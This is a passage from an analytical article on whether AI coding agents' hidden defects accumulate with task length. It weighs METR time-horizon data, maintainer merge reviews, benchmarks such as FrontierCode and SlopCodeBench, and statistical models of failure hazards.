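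The growth rates are even less certain. Straight lines through the logarithms of the horizons in the table give a doubling time of a little over 4 months by tests and about 14 months by maintainers' decisions. METR's own estimate is that the test horizon's doubling time is 9.8 months shorter, with a 95% confidence interval from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer. (Its chart labels the average difference between the horizons themselves as 27.5 hours, but the figures in the table show that this must be minutes.)

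The interval from −158 to 2 months includes nearly every answer of interest. At zero, the two horizons double at the same pace, as they would under a fixed discount with a shared slope. Near −158, the review horizon takes over 13 years longer to double than the test horizon and has practically stopped growing, as it would if defects accumulated at a constant rate and the review horizon had nearly reached its ceiling. At 2, the review horizon grows slightly faster than the test horizon.

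The interval is lopsided because doubling time is the inverse of the growth rate. A review horizon that doubles 0.9 times a year has a doubling time of about 13 months. If the true rate were 0.1 doublings a year, the doubling time would be ten years. Five models are too few to rule out such a low rate. Leaving out GPT-5 cuts the review horizon's estimated doubling time from about 14 months to about 8. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead makes the fitted review horizon shrink slightly over time, so it has no doubling time.

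Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, argued that even two- to tenfold gaps close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that pace, a sevenfold gap, or 2.8 doublings, would close in 8 to 17 months. This holds only if the review horizon doubles as fast as the test horizon, and METR's data can't establish that.

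Comparing acceptance rates on short and long tasks directly would be more informative than any of these ratios. The maintainers' estimates of how long each fix would have taken them could serve as the measure of task length. METR's published analysis uses length only for the horizons.

### Whether merge rates have stopped rising

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. It argued that merge rates hadn't improved since early 2025 and that AI programming ability had therefore stood still for over a year. If so, the test horizon would have grown while the review horizon stayed the same.

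The post compared three descriptions of the five merge rates: a steady upward slope, a single step up in late 2024, and no change at all. It scored them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each model in turn, fits the description to the other four, and measures how well it predicts the removed model's merge rate. The average squared error was lowest for no change (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the slope (0.0129).

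These numbers are much closer than they look, because they correspond to typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10 percentage points. Each merge rate comes from about 95 issues and has a standard error of around six points after the baseline correction, so differences of about one point in typical error over five predictions mean little.

The test is also biased toward the flat line because of when the models came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is from June 2024, and the other four are from February to September 2025. When the test removes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the sloping line has to extrapolate eight months back from four closely spaced models. Its typical error from chance alone is then about two and a half times the standard error of a single merge rate. With these dates and a standard error of six points, the flat line would predict better on average unless the true merge rate rose by more than about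 12 points a year. Only one model came out before the step, so removing it leaves no data for estimating the earlier level.

The result is better read as a sign that five models from two companies, in different price tiers, are too few to distinguish slow growth from none. Taken literally, it would also rule out the step up in late 2024 that the post describes as likely, since the best-scoring description has no change anywhere. Entropic Thoughts makes a stronger point in a postscript, noting that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

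### The earlier study and time to fix

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* took a similar approach on a smaller scale. It used 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from a project called hypothesis. The issues had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed 15 patches and found that none was ready to merge and that each had at least three of the five kinds of fault on their checklist.

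The staff's estimate of 26 minutes to fix a passing patch is an average over only four patches, and the lowest of the four estimates was 15 minutes. The average for all 15 patches, including those that failed their tests, was 42 minutes. The staff hadn't written the original fixes and made these estimates by comparing each AI patch with the human one.

Despite the weak data, time to fix is a useful measure because it separates a patch that lacks a paragraph of documentation from one that needs a redesign, while both count as rejections in a merge decision. The gap between the two measures grows with task length. Suppose serious hidden defects arise at a steady rate of one per 5.8 hours of human work, as in the earlier example with a four-hour half-life, and each takes half an hour to repair. A four-hour task then needs about 20 minutes of repairs on average, and a 40-hour task about three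 and a half hours. Repairs take around 9% of the original work in both cases, yet reviewers would accept half of the four-hour solutions and only one in a thousand of the 40-hour ones.

Accumulating defects can therefore sharply reduce acceptance on long tasks even if the work remains quick to fix. The outcome would be worse if defects interacted, so that each took longer to fix in a larger change. Testing for that requires repair times at several task lengths, but METR has estimates for only four passing patches.

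### Comparing METR's two studies

METR notes that the human patches in the August study averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in its SWE-bench sample. Reviewers accepted none of the passing AI patches in the August study and about 39% in the March study, before any baseline correction. Almost everything else also differed between the two studies, so this comparison does not establish that acceptance falls as tasks get longer.

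| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | stdlib-js, hypothesis | scikit-learn, Sphinx, pytest |
| Reviewers | METR staff | Project maintainers |
| Passing AI patches reviewed | 4 | 265 |
| Standard for acceptance | No fault on a five-item checklist | Maintainer's overall judgment |
| Missing or inadequate tests | Grounds for rejection | Overlooked |
| Human baseline | None | 68% |

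With only four passing patches, chance could explain the difference. If the true acceptance rate had been 39%, as in March, reviewers would have rejected all four about 14% of the time. The rules also differed. All four patches had inadequate tests, which was enough for rejection in August, but in March METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

Lines of code are a poor guide to task length. Five hundred lines in 1.3 hours is more than six lines a minute, which suggests that much of the August work was routine. One of the stdlib-js tasks was to add a function that divides text without splitting an emoji. The core of the human solution was about 40 lines, but it came with 26 test cases, and the project also requires extensive documentation. Such requirements make patches larger and give maintainers more reasons to reject an AI's work, even if the AI makes no more mistakes per hour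 on long tasks.

### Newer models and larger changes

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with newer models, and the newest model in that review is now more than a year old. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what they would require before merging a solution to each task. Tests and language models then grade every submission against those criteria. A submission scores zero if it violates any "blocker", a requirement the maintainer would insist on.

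One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so no ordinary test would have failed. But if someone later redirected warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each, a flaw the maintainer had made a blocker.

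In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led the benchmark, with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These results provide little evidence about the effect of task length, because Lu and colleagues made tasks harder by requiring better code, not larger patches.

The second version does have larger tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the new reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files than those in version 1.1. All eight models that Cognition compared scored lower on the new version, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% to 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, so each kept at least 80% of its earlier score. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%.

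This pattern would fit accumulation, with the best models introducing defects more slowly, but it would also fit several other explanations. Cognition raised its standards at the same time, with 43% more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. The score also combines S(t) and q(t), because a patch that doesn't work and a working patch that a maintainer would reject both get zero. Finally, the benchmark has no human baseline, and some merged human work might not meet its standard, since the reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0.

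Records of real pull requests cover far more work but are much less controlled. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that projects had merged 71%. The unmerged ones tended to change more lines and more files, as accumulation would predict. They also failed more automatic checks, so part of the difference is due to S(t) rather than hidden defects. There is no comparison with human pull requests of the same size, so the result may only show that large changes are harder to get merged, whoever writes them.

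A merge in ordinary work is also weaker evidence of quality than a blind review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged AI fixes for slow code and found that nine brought no significant speedup or made the code slower. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, those tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't have shown the maintainer that the fix worked. Because maintainers can miss such defects, real merge rates can overstate q(t) as a careful reviewer would judge it.

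*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses real merges to test whether benchmark gains carry over to everyday work. From June 12 to July 1, 2026, a US export control directive left customers without Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The best available substitute scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. The study compared the merge rates of Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension with those of developers who had never used the model. The conclusion in its title is what one would expect if tests overstate progress, but it doesn't show that hidden defects are the cause. Developers may give a weaker model easier jobs or correct more of its work before merging.

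Another way to find hidden defects is to check whether merged code is later fixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Within a project, the clearest sign that a pull request would need a later fix was its number of commits, or separately saved edits. More commits could mean a longer task, which would support accumulation, or a short task that the AI struggled to get right.

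## Reading existing time-horizon data

METR has published the results of tens of thousands of AI runs on tasks with known human times. These data measure S(t) and can provide only indirect evidence about q(t). If AIs improve as fast on untidy work as on tidy work, they are more likely to be improving just as fast at whatever reviewers care about. How success falls with task length might also show whether mistakes compound.

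### Messy tasks, pull requests and SWE-bench

Kwa and colleagues tested in three ways whether their trend holds on more realistic work. The first was the messiness comparison described earlier. AIs did worse on messier tasks, but their performance on them improved about as fast as on less messy tasks and showed no sign of a plateau.

A constant penalty would produce this pattern. If messiness divides the odds of success by three at every task length, and β = 1, then every AI's horizon is a third as long on messy tasks as on tidy ones, and both horizons double at the same rate.

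Up to early 2025, AI progress on messy tasks didn't lag behind progress on other tasks, which favors a fixed discount. Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs and noticed that AIs struggled where there was no clear feedback or where they had to look for information, both of which make a task messy. Hidden defects give no feedback either. In 12 of the 31 failed GPT-4 runs, the AI kept repeating actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of the 32 failed o1 runs. Reacting better to failed actions doesn't help an AI notice that it has duplicated a function. If AIs had improved only at skills like this, their progress on messy tasks should have lagged.

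This inference is weak for several reasons. Messiness lowered S(t), but that doesn't show how q(t) changed. The comparison is also between generations of AI, so it can't show whether defects build up in any one AI's work. Finally, even the messier tasks had an automatic scorer and a clear goal. Kwa and colleagues don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks an AI would need to master to automate software engineering jobs.

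The second test used METR's own pull requests, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers and the AIs' results fitted the contractors' times better. So even when code has no hidden defects, familiarity with a project can change the apparent time horizon by as much as the sevenfold gap that METR's maintainer review found for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test covered only five issues, too few to draw any conclusion about the trend.

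The third test repeated the time-horizon analysis on SWE-bench Verified. Growth was again exponential but faster, with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own suite for models released in 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates explain the difference. The SWE-bench annotators underestimated how long contractors take, most of all on the easiest tasks, which makes weak models look weaker than they are and steepens the trend.

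For example, suppose tasks labeled 5 minutes actually take a contractor 15, while tasks labeled an hour do take about an hour. An AI that progresses from the first group to the second appears to improve 12-fold (3.6 doublings) but has improved only fourfold (two doublings), so the measured doubling time is a little over half the true one.

Hidden defects could distort the trend in the same way, but the direction would depend on whether q(t) rises or falls. SWE-bench is a useful precedent because a length-dependent error in this widely used benchmark seems to have roughly halved an estimated doubling time.

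METR's main data may still contain two errors of this kind. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa of METR relays a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so the apparent acceleration in 2025 would be distorted if their lengths were systematically misjudged. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to check.

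The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which METR attributes to a slightly different distribution of difficulty among the new tasks. Over two years, a doubling time of 109 days gives 6.7 doublings and one of 89 days gives 8.2, which makes the final horizon almost three times as long. Two kinds of task can therefore be found to show "similar" trends even if the gap between their horizons grows this much.

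### Other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the comparison beyond software by estimating horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving system. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope, so for those METR assumed the average slope from its own suite (a β of about 0.87 on the scale used here).

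| Domain | Horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, math contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

Computer use is the strongest evidence for a fixed discount. A 50-fold gap in time horizon is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind software, and the lag held steady. If domains this different improve in parallel, it is more plausible that accepted success and test-graded success do too.

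But computer use may be a real example of accumulation with a falling error rate, the case in which the two horizons keep a constant ratio. Inaccurate mouse clicks are the likely cause of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them. A longer task needs more clicks, so it has more chances for a misclick. If that diagnosis is right, misclicks accumulate over each task, and the horizon still grew at the usual rate because newer AIs misclicked less often.

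Self-driving is harder to reconcile with a fixed discount. It was the only domain whose data did not come from a benchmark, and its horizon grew the slowest, doubling in 20 months. A domain that doubled every four months would grow 32-fold in that time, so the gap would widen by a factor of 16. This is weak evidence, since it is one case from a different industry and METR measured it differently. But the domains that grew in parallel were all benchmarks, which people tend to build where they expect progress soon and which AI companies can easily train on. METR says it doesn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is, or whether it is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate.

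Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress have accelerated since 2024, but it similarly cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

### METR's November 2026 update

The test-graded trend has not slowed since then. Faisal, cited earlier, reports that the latest doubling time is 3.6 months, on a suite to which Kinniment and colleagues had added new tasks. Results were somewhat worse on costlier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

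Some of the open-ended tasks called for judgment that automatic tests can't measure. In one, AIs designed new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, AIs scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task gives an AI the fast feedback it would get from a failing test.

This is closer to a maintainer's decision than anything in the original suite, because an expert judged whether the work was worth using. It suggests that a gap between test results and human judgments of the work persists in 2026. But designing an evaluation is different from fixing a bug. A success rate of zero also gives no useful ratio or trend, so we can't predict from it whether the next generation of AIs will score 5% or 50%.

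Companies' own records give a more pessimistic picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents perform in the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

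Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these records with the horizons expected from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the expected horizon was 33 times the horizon recorded inside OpenAI and 41 times the one recorded inside Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend.

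A ratio of 33 sounds like strong evidence against a fixed discount, but at 80% success it takes very little to produce one. Setting accepted success to 0.8 in the constant-factor model gives

t = h(c/0.8 − 1)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80% test horizon is a quarter of *h*. If *c* is 0.806, meaning that 19% of otherwise successful work fails for reasons unrelated to length, the 80% accepted horizon is 33 times shorter than the test horizon. If *c* fell to 0.803, it would be 66 times shorter, and at 0.8 there would be no 80% accepted horizon. Impossible tasks, one of the objections Naam responds to, would act as this kind of discount.

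The internal success rates also seem to fall quite slowly with task length. Naam puts the frontier's expected 80% horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. A drop from 80% success at 12 minutes to 46% at around three hours implies a slope (β) of a little under 0.6, compared with 0.8 to 1 on METR's suite. If defects built up with length, the internal curve should have been steeper than the benchmark's.

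The two figures in that calculation may come from different months and models, so the result is only suggestive. A mixture of easy and hard kinds of work would also flatten the curve, and the spread from 79% to 25% suggests a wide mixture. Either way, the company data show a large difference in level between benchmarks and real work, but not that defects accumulate.

### What a success curve can reveal about compounding errors

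Another approach is to look at how quickly test-graded success falls with task length. The usual measure is the hazard, the chance of failing in the next minute of human work given no failure so far. The hazard should rise as a task goes on if early mistakes make later ones more likely, and fall if an AI that has got through the first hour has probably understood the problem.

Ord's original half-life account assumed a constant hazard rate, which implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was only a quarter to a sixth as long, so success rates fall sooner on short tasks, and more gradually on long ones, than they would under a constant hazard rate.

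A Weibull curve can fit this, because it has an extra parameter κ that lets the hazard change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, rises if κ > 1 and falls if κ < 1. An 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon implies a κ of about 0.8 to 0.6. As Zhao recounts, Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves in January 2026 and found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AIs and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind the following month and concluded that hazards probably decline as a task goes on.

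The 80% horizons behind this argument are less reliable than they look. Kwa points out in a note for METR that the fitted logistic curve has only two parameters, so it can't match the top and bottom of the success curve separately, and better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon. Jonas Moss found, in an analysis Zhao also describes, that allowing for differences between tasks of the same length changed 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. This uncertainty also weakens the earlier argument that review horizons would keep pace because the 80% and 50% horizons have doubled at nearly the same rate.

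Even with perfect measurements, average success rates can show a declining hazard when no AI becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours, with a constant hazard in each. Average success is 71% at one hour, 38% at four hours and 25% at eight. The apparent failure rate is 29% in the first hour but only about 10% an hour between four and eight hours, because by then nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks.

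Zhao's November 2026 paper makes this precise. It gives each task its own difficulty *Z* and writes the chance of passing as

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

where *k* describes how the hazard changes within a task. Averaging over tasks with different values of *Z* gives the success curve that METR measures. Zhao proves that a logistic curve with slope β can come from any *k* equal to or greater than β, provided the difficulties have the right distribution. With β = 0.8, the same curve fits a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a steeply rising one (k = 2). More tasks or more precise timings would not help, because the three cases predict exactly the same average at every length.

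### Repeated runs

Running an AI several times on the same task does separate these cases. The chance that two independent runs both pass is p², or

e^(−2Z(t/s)^k)

This is the chance of passing once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, passing a task twice is as hard as passing one task of double the length. If the hazard rises, the two shorter runs are easier, because neither reaches the later part where failure is more likely. The table gives the results at an AI's own test horizon, with β = 0.8.

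| Hazard within each task | One run passes | Two runs both pass | Two runs are as hard as one task this many times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 2.4 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% | 2.0 |
| Rises (k = 2) | 50% | 43% | 1.4 |

In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task usually have the same result. METR splits the tasks near GPT-5's horizon into equal thirds: always passed, never passed and mixed. If the mixed third averages a 50% pass rate, two runs of the same task both pass about 42% of the time, close to the bottom row. Nguyen and Fithian report that 83% of repeated-run sets across all AIs and tasks were unanimous, while a model that assumes independent runs predicts about 60%.

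Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public data releases, which contain 41,629 and 24,008 runs. For the median frontier AI (frontier meaning a horizon of at least 100 minutes), succeeding at two tasks of the same length was as hard as succeeding at one task 1.3 times as long in the first release and 1.4 times as long in the second. Both figures are well below two, which suggests a rising hazard. No AI in either release had a 95% interval that clearly indicated a falling hazard.

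Runs launched together may fail together, for example because of a shared server problem, and that would look like agreement caused by the task. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches. All five frontier AIs in the first release still had intervals below two, as did three of the five that could be tested in the second. But when Zhao restricted the second release to tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten frontier AIs had an interval clearly below two, so the finding depends partly on experts' guesses about how long tasks take.

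Reading *k* as something that happens during a task requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a long task behaves like a short one continued. This is the larger difficulty, because METR's long tasks aren't continuations of its short ones. For example, one 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, while one eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

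Without the assumption, a *k* above 1 means only that difficulty for AIs grows more than proportionally with human time. Errors might compound, or eight-hour tasks might need expertise that one-hour tasks don't. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because they don't include the same task at different lengths.

All of these curves describe failures that tests detect. If two AIs passed and failed exactly the same runs, but one wrote clean code and the other left a serious hidden defect every few hours, their entries in METR's data would be identical, as would every hazard estimated from them. A rising hazard could come from hidden defects that eventually break something, or equally from mistakes that were visible all along. Zhao's method could in principle use reviewers' decisions instead of test results, but it would need several reviewed attempts by the same AI at the same task,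 and METR's maintainer review had only one attempt per AI at each task.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The curves are directly useful for interpreting the review horizons that METR has already measured. To find the flat stretch, Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AIs to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AIs, then plotted difficulty against the time each task takes humans.

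METR's Alexander Barry had already tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each AI in a note on modeling assumptions, but these curves predicted no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian instead used the same curve for all AIs, which gave them much more data to estimate its shape. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where straight lines had fit worst.

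To see how the flat stretch affects the gap between test and review horizons, suppose that doubling a task's length halves the odds of passing, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it cuts them by only 13%, a figure chosen to make the curve nearly flat. Suppose also that reviewers accept 75% of passing solutions at every length, so there is no accumulation.

| Test horizon | Review horizon | Gap |
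|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 2× |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 7× |
| 30 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 17× |
| 50 minutes | 12 minutes | 4× |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2× |
| 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 2× |

The gap grows more than eightfold and then shrinks back to where it started, although reviewers' behavior never changes. Growth rates are just as misleading. As the test horizon rises from 2 to 30 minutes, almost four doublings, the review horizon less than doubles. When the test horizon then doubles to an hour, the review horizon jumps from 1.7 minutes to 30.

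METR's maintainer review covered nearly the same range, with test horizons from 4 to 50 minutes, and its gaps also widened and then narrowed as test horizons grew. A fixed discount combined with a flat stretch could produce both that pattern and the slow growth of the review horizon. Nobody has checked whether SWE-bench Verified's difficulty curve is flat in the same place, so the match may be a coincidence. But until someone does, the review's ratios and doubling times can't count as evidence for accumulation.

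One way around the problem is to compare abilities instead of horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each AI an ability score on the same scale as task difficulty, and a flat stretch in human time doesn't distort it. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. They conclude that METR's chart may inadvertently be tracking this kind of ability instead of a length of time. To study the gap between tests and review in the same way, one could score each AI once on test results and once on maintainers' decisions, then see whether the difference between the two scores changes from one generation to the next.

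The same problem could recur for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks beyond the current maximum of about 30 hours should follow the pattern of shorter ones, and the difficulty curve could flatten or steepen there. Leading AIs now have test horizons of about a working week, so a sudden change in the gap at those lengths might reflect the shape of that curve rather than the quality of the code.

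## Testing whether defects build up when agents extend their own code

METR's data can't show whether early mistakes make later work harder. Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer by giving an agent a series of programming tasks, each of which builds on the code it has already written. The results clearly show that the code's structure gets worse and broken features accumulate over successive tasks. There is much less evidence that this makes reviewers reject a growing share of the work that passes its tests.

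### How SlopCodeBench works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints, for 196 in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent builds a small program from a written specification. Each later checkpoint adds requirements, and the agent has to meet them by changing its own code from the previous checkpoint. The agent keeps no memory of the earlier conversation, so the code is its only record of its earlier work.

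The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. The agent decides how to organize the code. It never sees the tests, which cover the new requirements and repeat every test from earlier checkpoints.

In one problem, the agent builds a command-line tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool handles only Python files and looks for exact text or simple text patterns. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the third adds searches by code structure, so that one pattern can match any call to a given function, whatever its arguments. The fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints, while one that keeps each language's rules separate can add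 languages with few changes. Either design could pass the first checkpoint's tests.

In one solution, most of the program's decisions ended up in one function, find_matches_in_file(), which had reached 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint. A single loop in it contained separate branches for each kind of rule and each source of matches. A reviewer would probably have asked for smaller functions long before then, but the tests check only the output.

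### Two measures of decay

The first measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is the number of points where a function can take one of two paths, plus one. Each function *f* gets a mass that also reflects its number of lines:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

Erosion is the share of all functions' combined mass that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has two functions of complexity 4 and 16 lines each, and one of complexity 12 and 36 lines. Their masses are 16, 16 and 72, so erosion is 72/104, or 69%. If someone splits the large function into three functions of complexity 5 or less, erosion falls to zero, even though the program has the same decision points.

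The second measure, verbosity, is the share of redundant lines. A line counts as redundant if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicates code elsewhere in the program. Typical examples are a variable used only once and a check for an empty list just before a loop that would skip an empty list anyway.

### From the first checkpoint to the last

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved every checkpoint of any problem. The best, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion increased during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%.

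| Average over all models | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, core features | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Pass rate, handling of errors | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Pass rate, wider checks of functionality | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Functions with a complexity of at least 10 | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | 27.5 | 69.0 |

The clearest example of decay comes from a problem called forge, which has eight checkpoints. The main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92, with an increase at every checkpoint. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options. By the end, the agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

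The average cost of a checkpoint also grew 2.2-fold from first to last. This is weak evidence of decay, because an agent has to read more code as a program grows, even if the program is well organized.

### Comparison with human projects

Human code decays too, so Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each one's history.

| | Human repositories | Agents' code |
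|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |

Only 18 of the 473 human repositories were as verbose as the average agent program. But verbosity rose almost as often in human projects as in agents' work, so the claim that agents are worse at keeping code concise over time depends on how much verbosity grew per step. This is the weakest comparison in the table because the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step adds a feature to a young program, and even at late checkpoints it changes lines equal to about 30% of the code. A human step is the interval between two randomly chosen commits, which might be an afternoon or several years.

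The programs also differ in kind, since the agents wrote small tools from scratch and the human sample includes large, mature libraries. A fairer test would have people solve the same 36 problems under the same rules.

### What quality instructions changed

METR suggested that better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems its maintainers saw. Orlanski and colleagues tested this with three OpenAI models. In the baseline prompt, they told the agent only to implement the specification. In an "anti-slop" prompt, they also told it to avoid oversized functions, needless checks and deep nesting. The table shows averages over all checkpoints, with the baseline first and the anti-slop prompt second.

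| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The agents wrote much better code from the first checkpoint, but it then deteriorated about as fast as before. A third prompt, which told the agent to plan first and tidy up at the end, had a similar but smaller effect. With these prompts, the quality measures still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved from start to finish. The agents also seemed to solve fewer checkpoints with these prompts, though the average loss for the anti-slop prompt was only about five out of 196, which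 could be chance.

If hidden defects behave like erosion, a quality prompt raises *c* in the mixed model q(t) = c × e^(−λt) but does not change λ, so its benefit is limited. For an AI that passes every test and has a defect half-life of four hours, raising *c* from 0.75 to 0.9 lengthens the review horizon from 2.3 to 3.4 hours.

Repeating the instructions during the work has a stronger effect. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) ran four newer models on 35 SlopCodeBench problems and sent a message with general advice about readable code after each turn in which the agent changed a file. At the last checkpoint, erosion was 0.13 to 0.38 lower than without the messages, depending on the model. For Claude Haiku 5.5, erosion had almost disappeared, at 0.046. When the messages also listed every changed function with a complexity above 6, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every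 checkpoint for all four models. So erosion is avoidable when agents extend their own code.

### Whether decayed code leads to failure

Erosion, the concentration of complexity in a program, would matter most if it made later work fail, but Orlanski and colleagues found almost no sign of this. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018. Long programs are harder to extend, and the number of lines was a better predictor of the pass rate, at −0.212. It was also a much better predictor of the next checkpoint's cost, at 0.502 compared with 0.167 for erosion.

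Chapados and colleagues provide a stronger test because their complexity messages removed nearly all the erosion. Compared with the general advice alone, those messages changed the share of hidden tests that passed at the last checkpoint by only 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +1.8. If erosion had been causing many of the failures, removing it should have raised that share by more.

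The agents may have improved the score more than the code. Much of the improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones. When Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function with a single caller were part of that caller, only 8% to 18% of the reduction remained for three of the four models. The total number of branches in those models' code still fell by 14% to 21%, so some of the simplification was real. Chapados and colleagues expect tidier code to be useful in much larger programs, which current benchmarks don't include.

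*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) reached a similar result with existing projects. The researchers made a clean and a messy version of each of six repositories, keeping the behavior the same, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of hidden tests on the clean code and 92.1% on the messy code. On the clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool that defined "clean" in the experiment, so the lack of any effect on pass rates runs against their employer's interest. But pass rates were already above 90%, which left little room for clean code to improve them.

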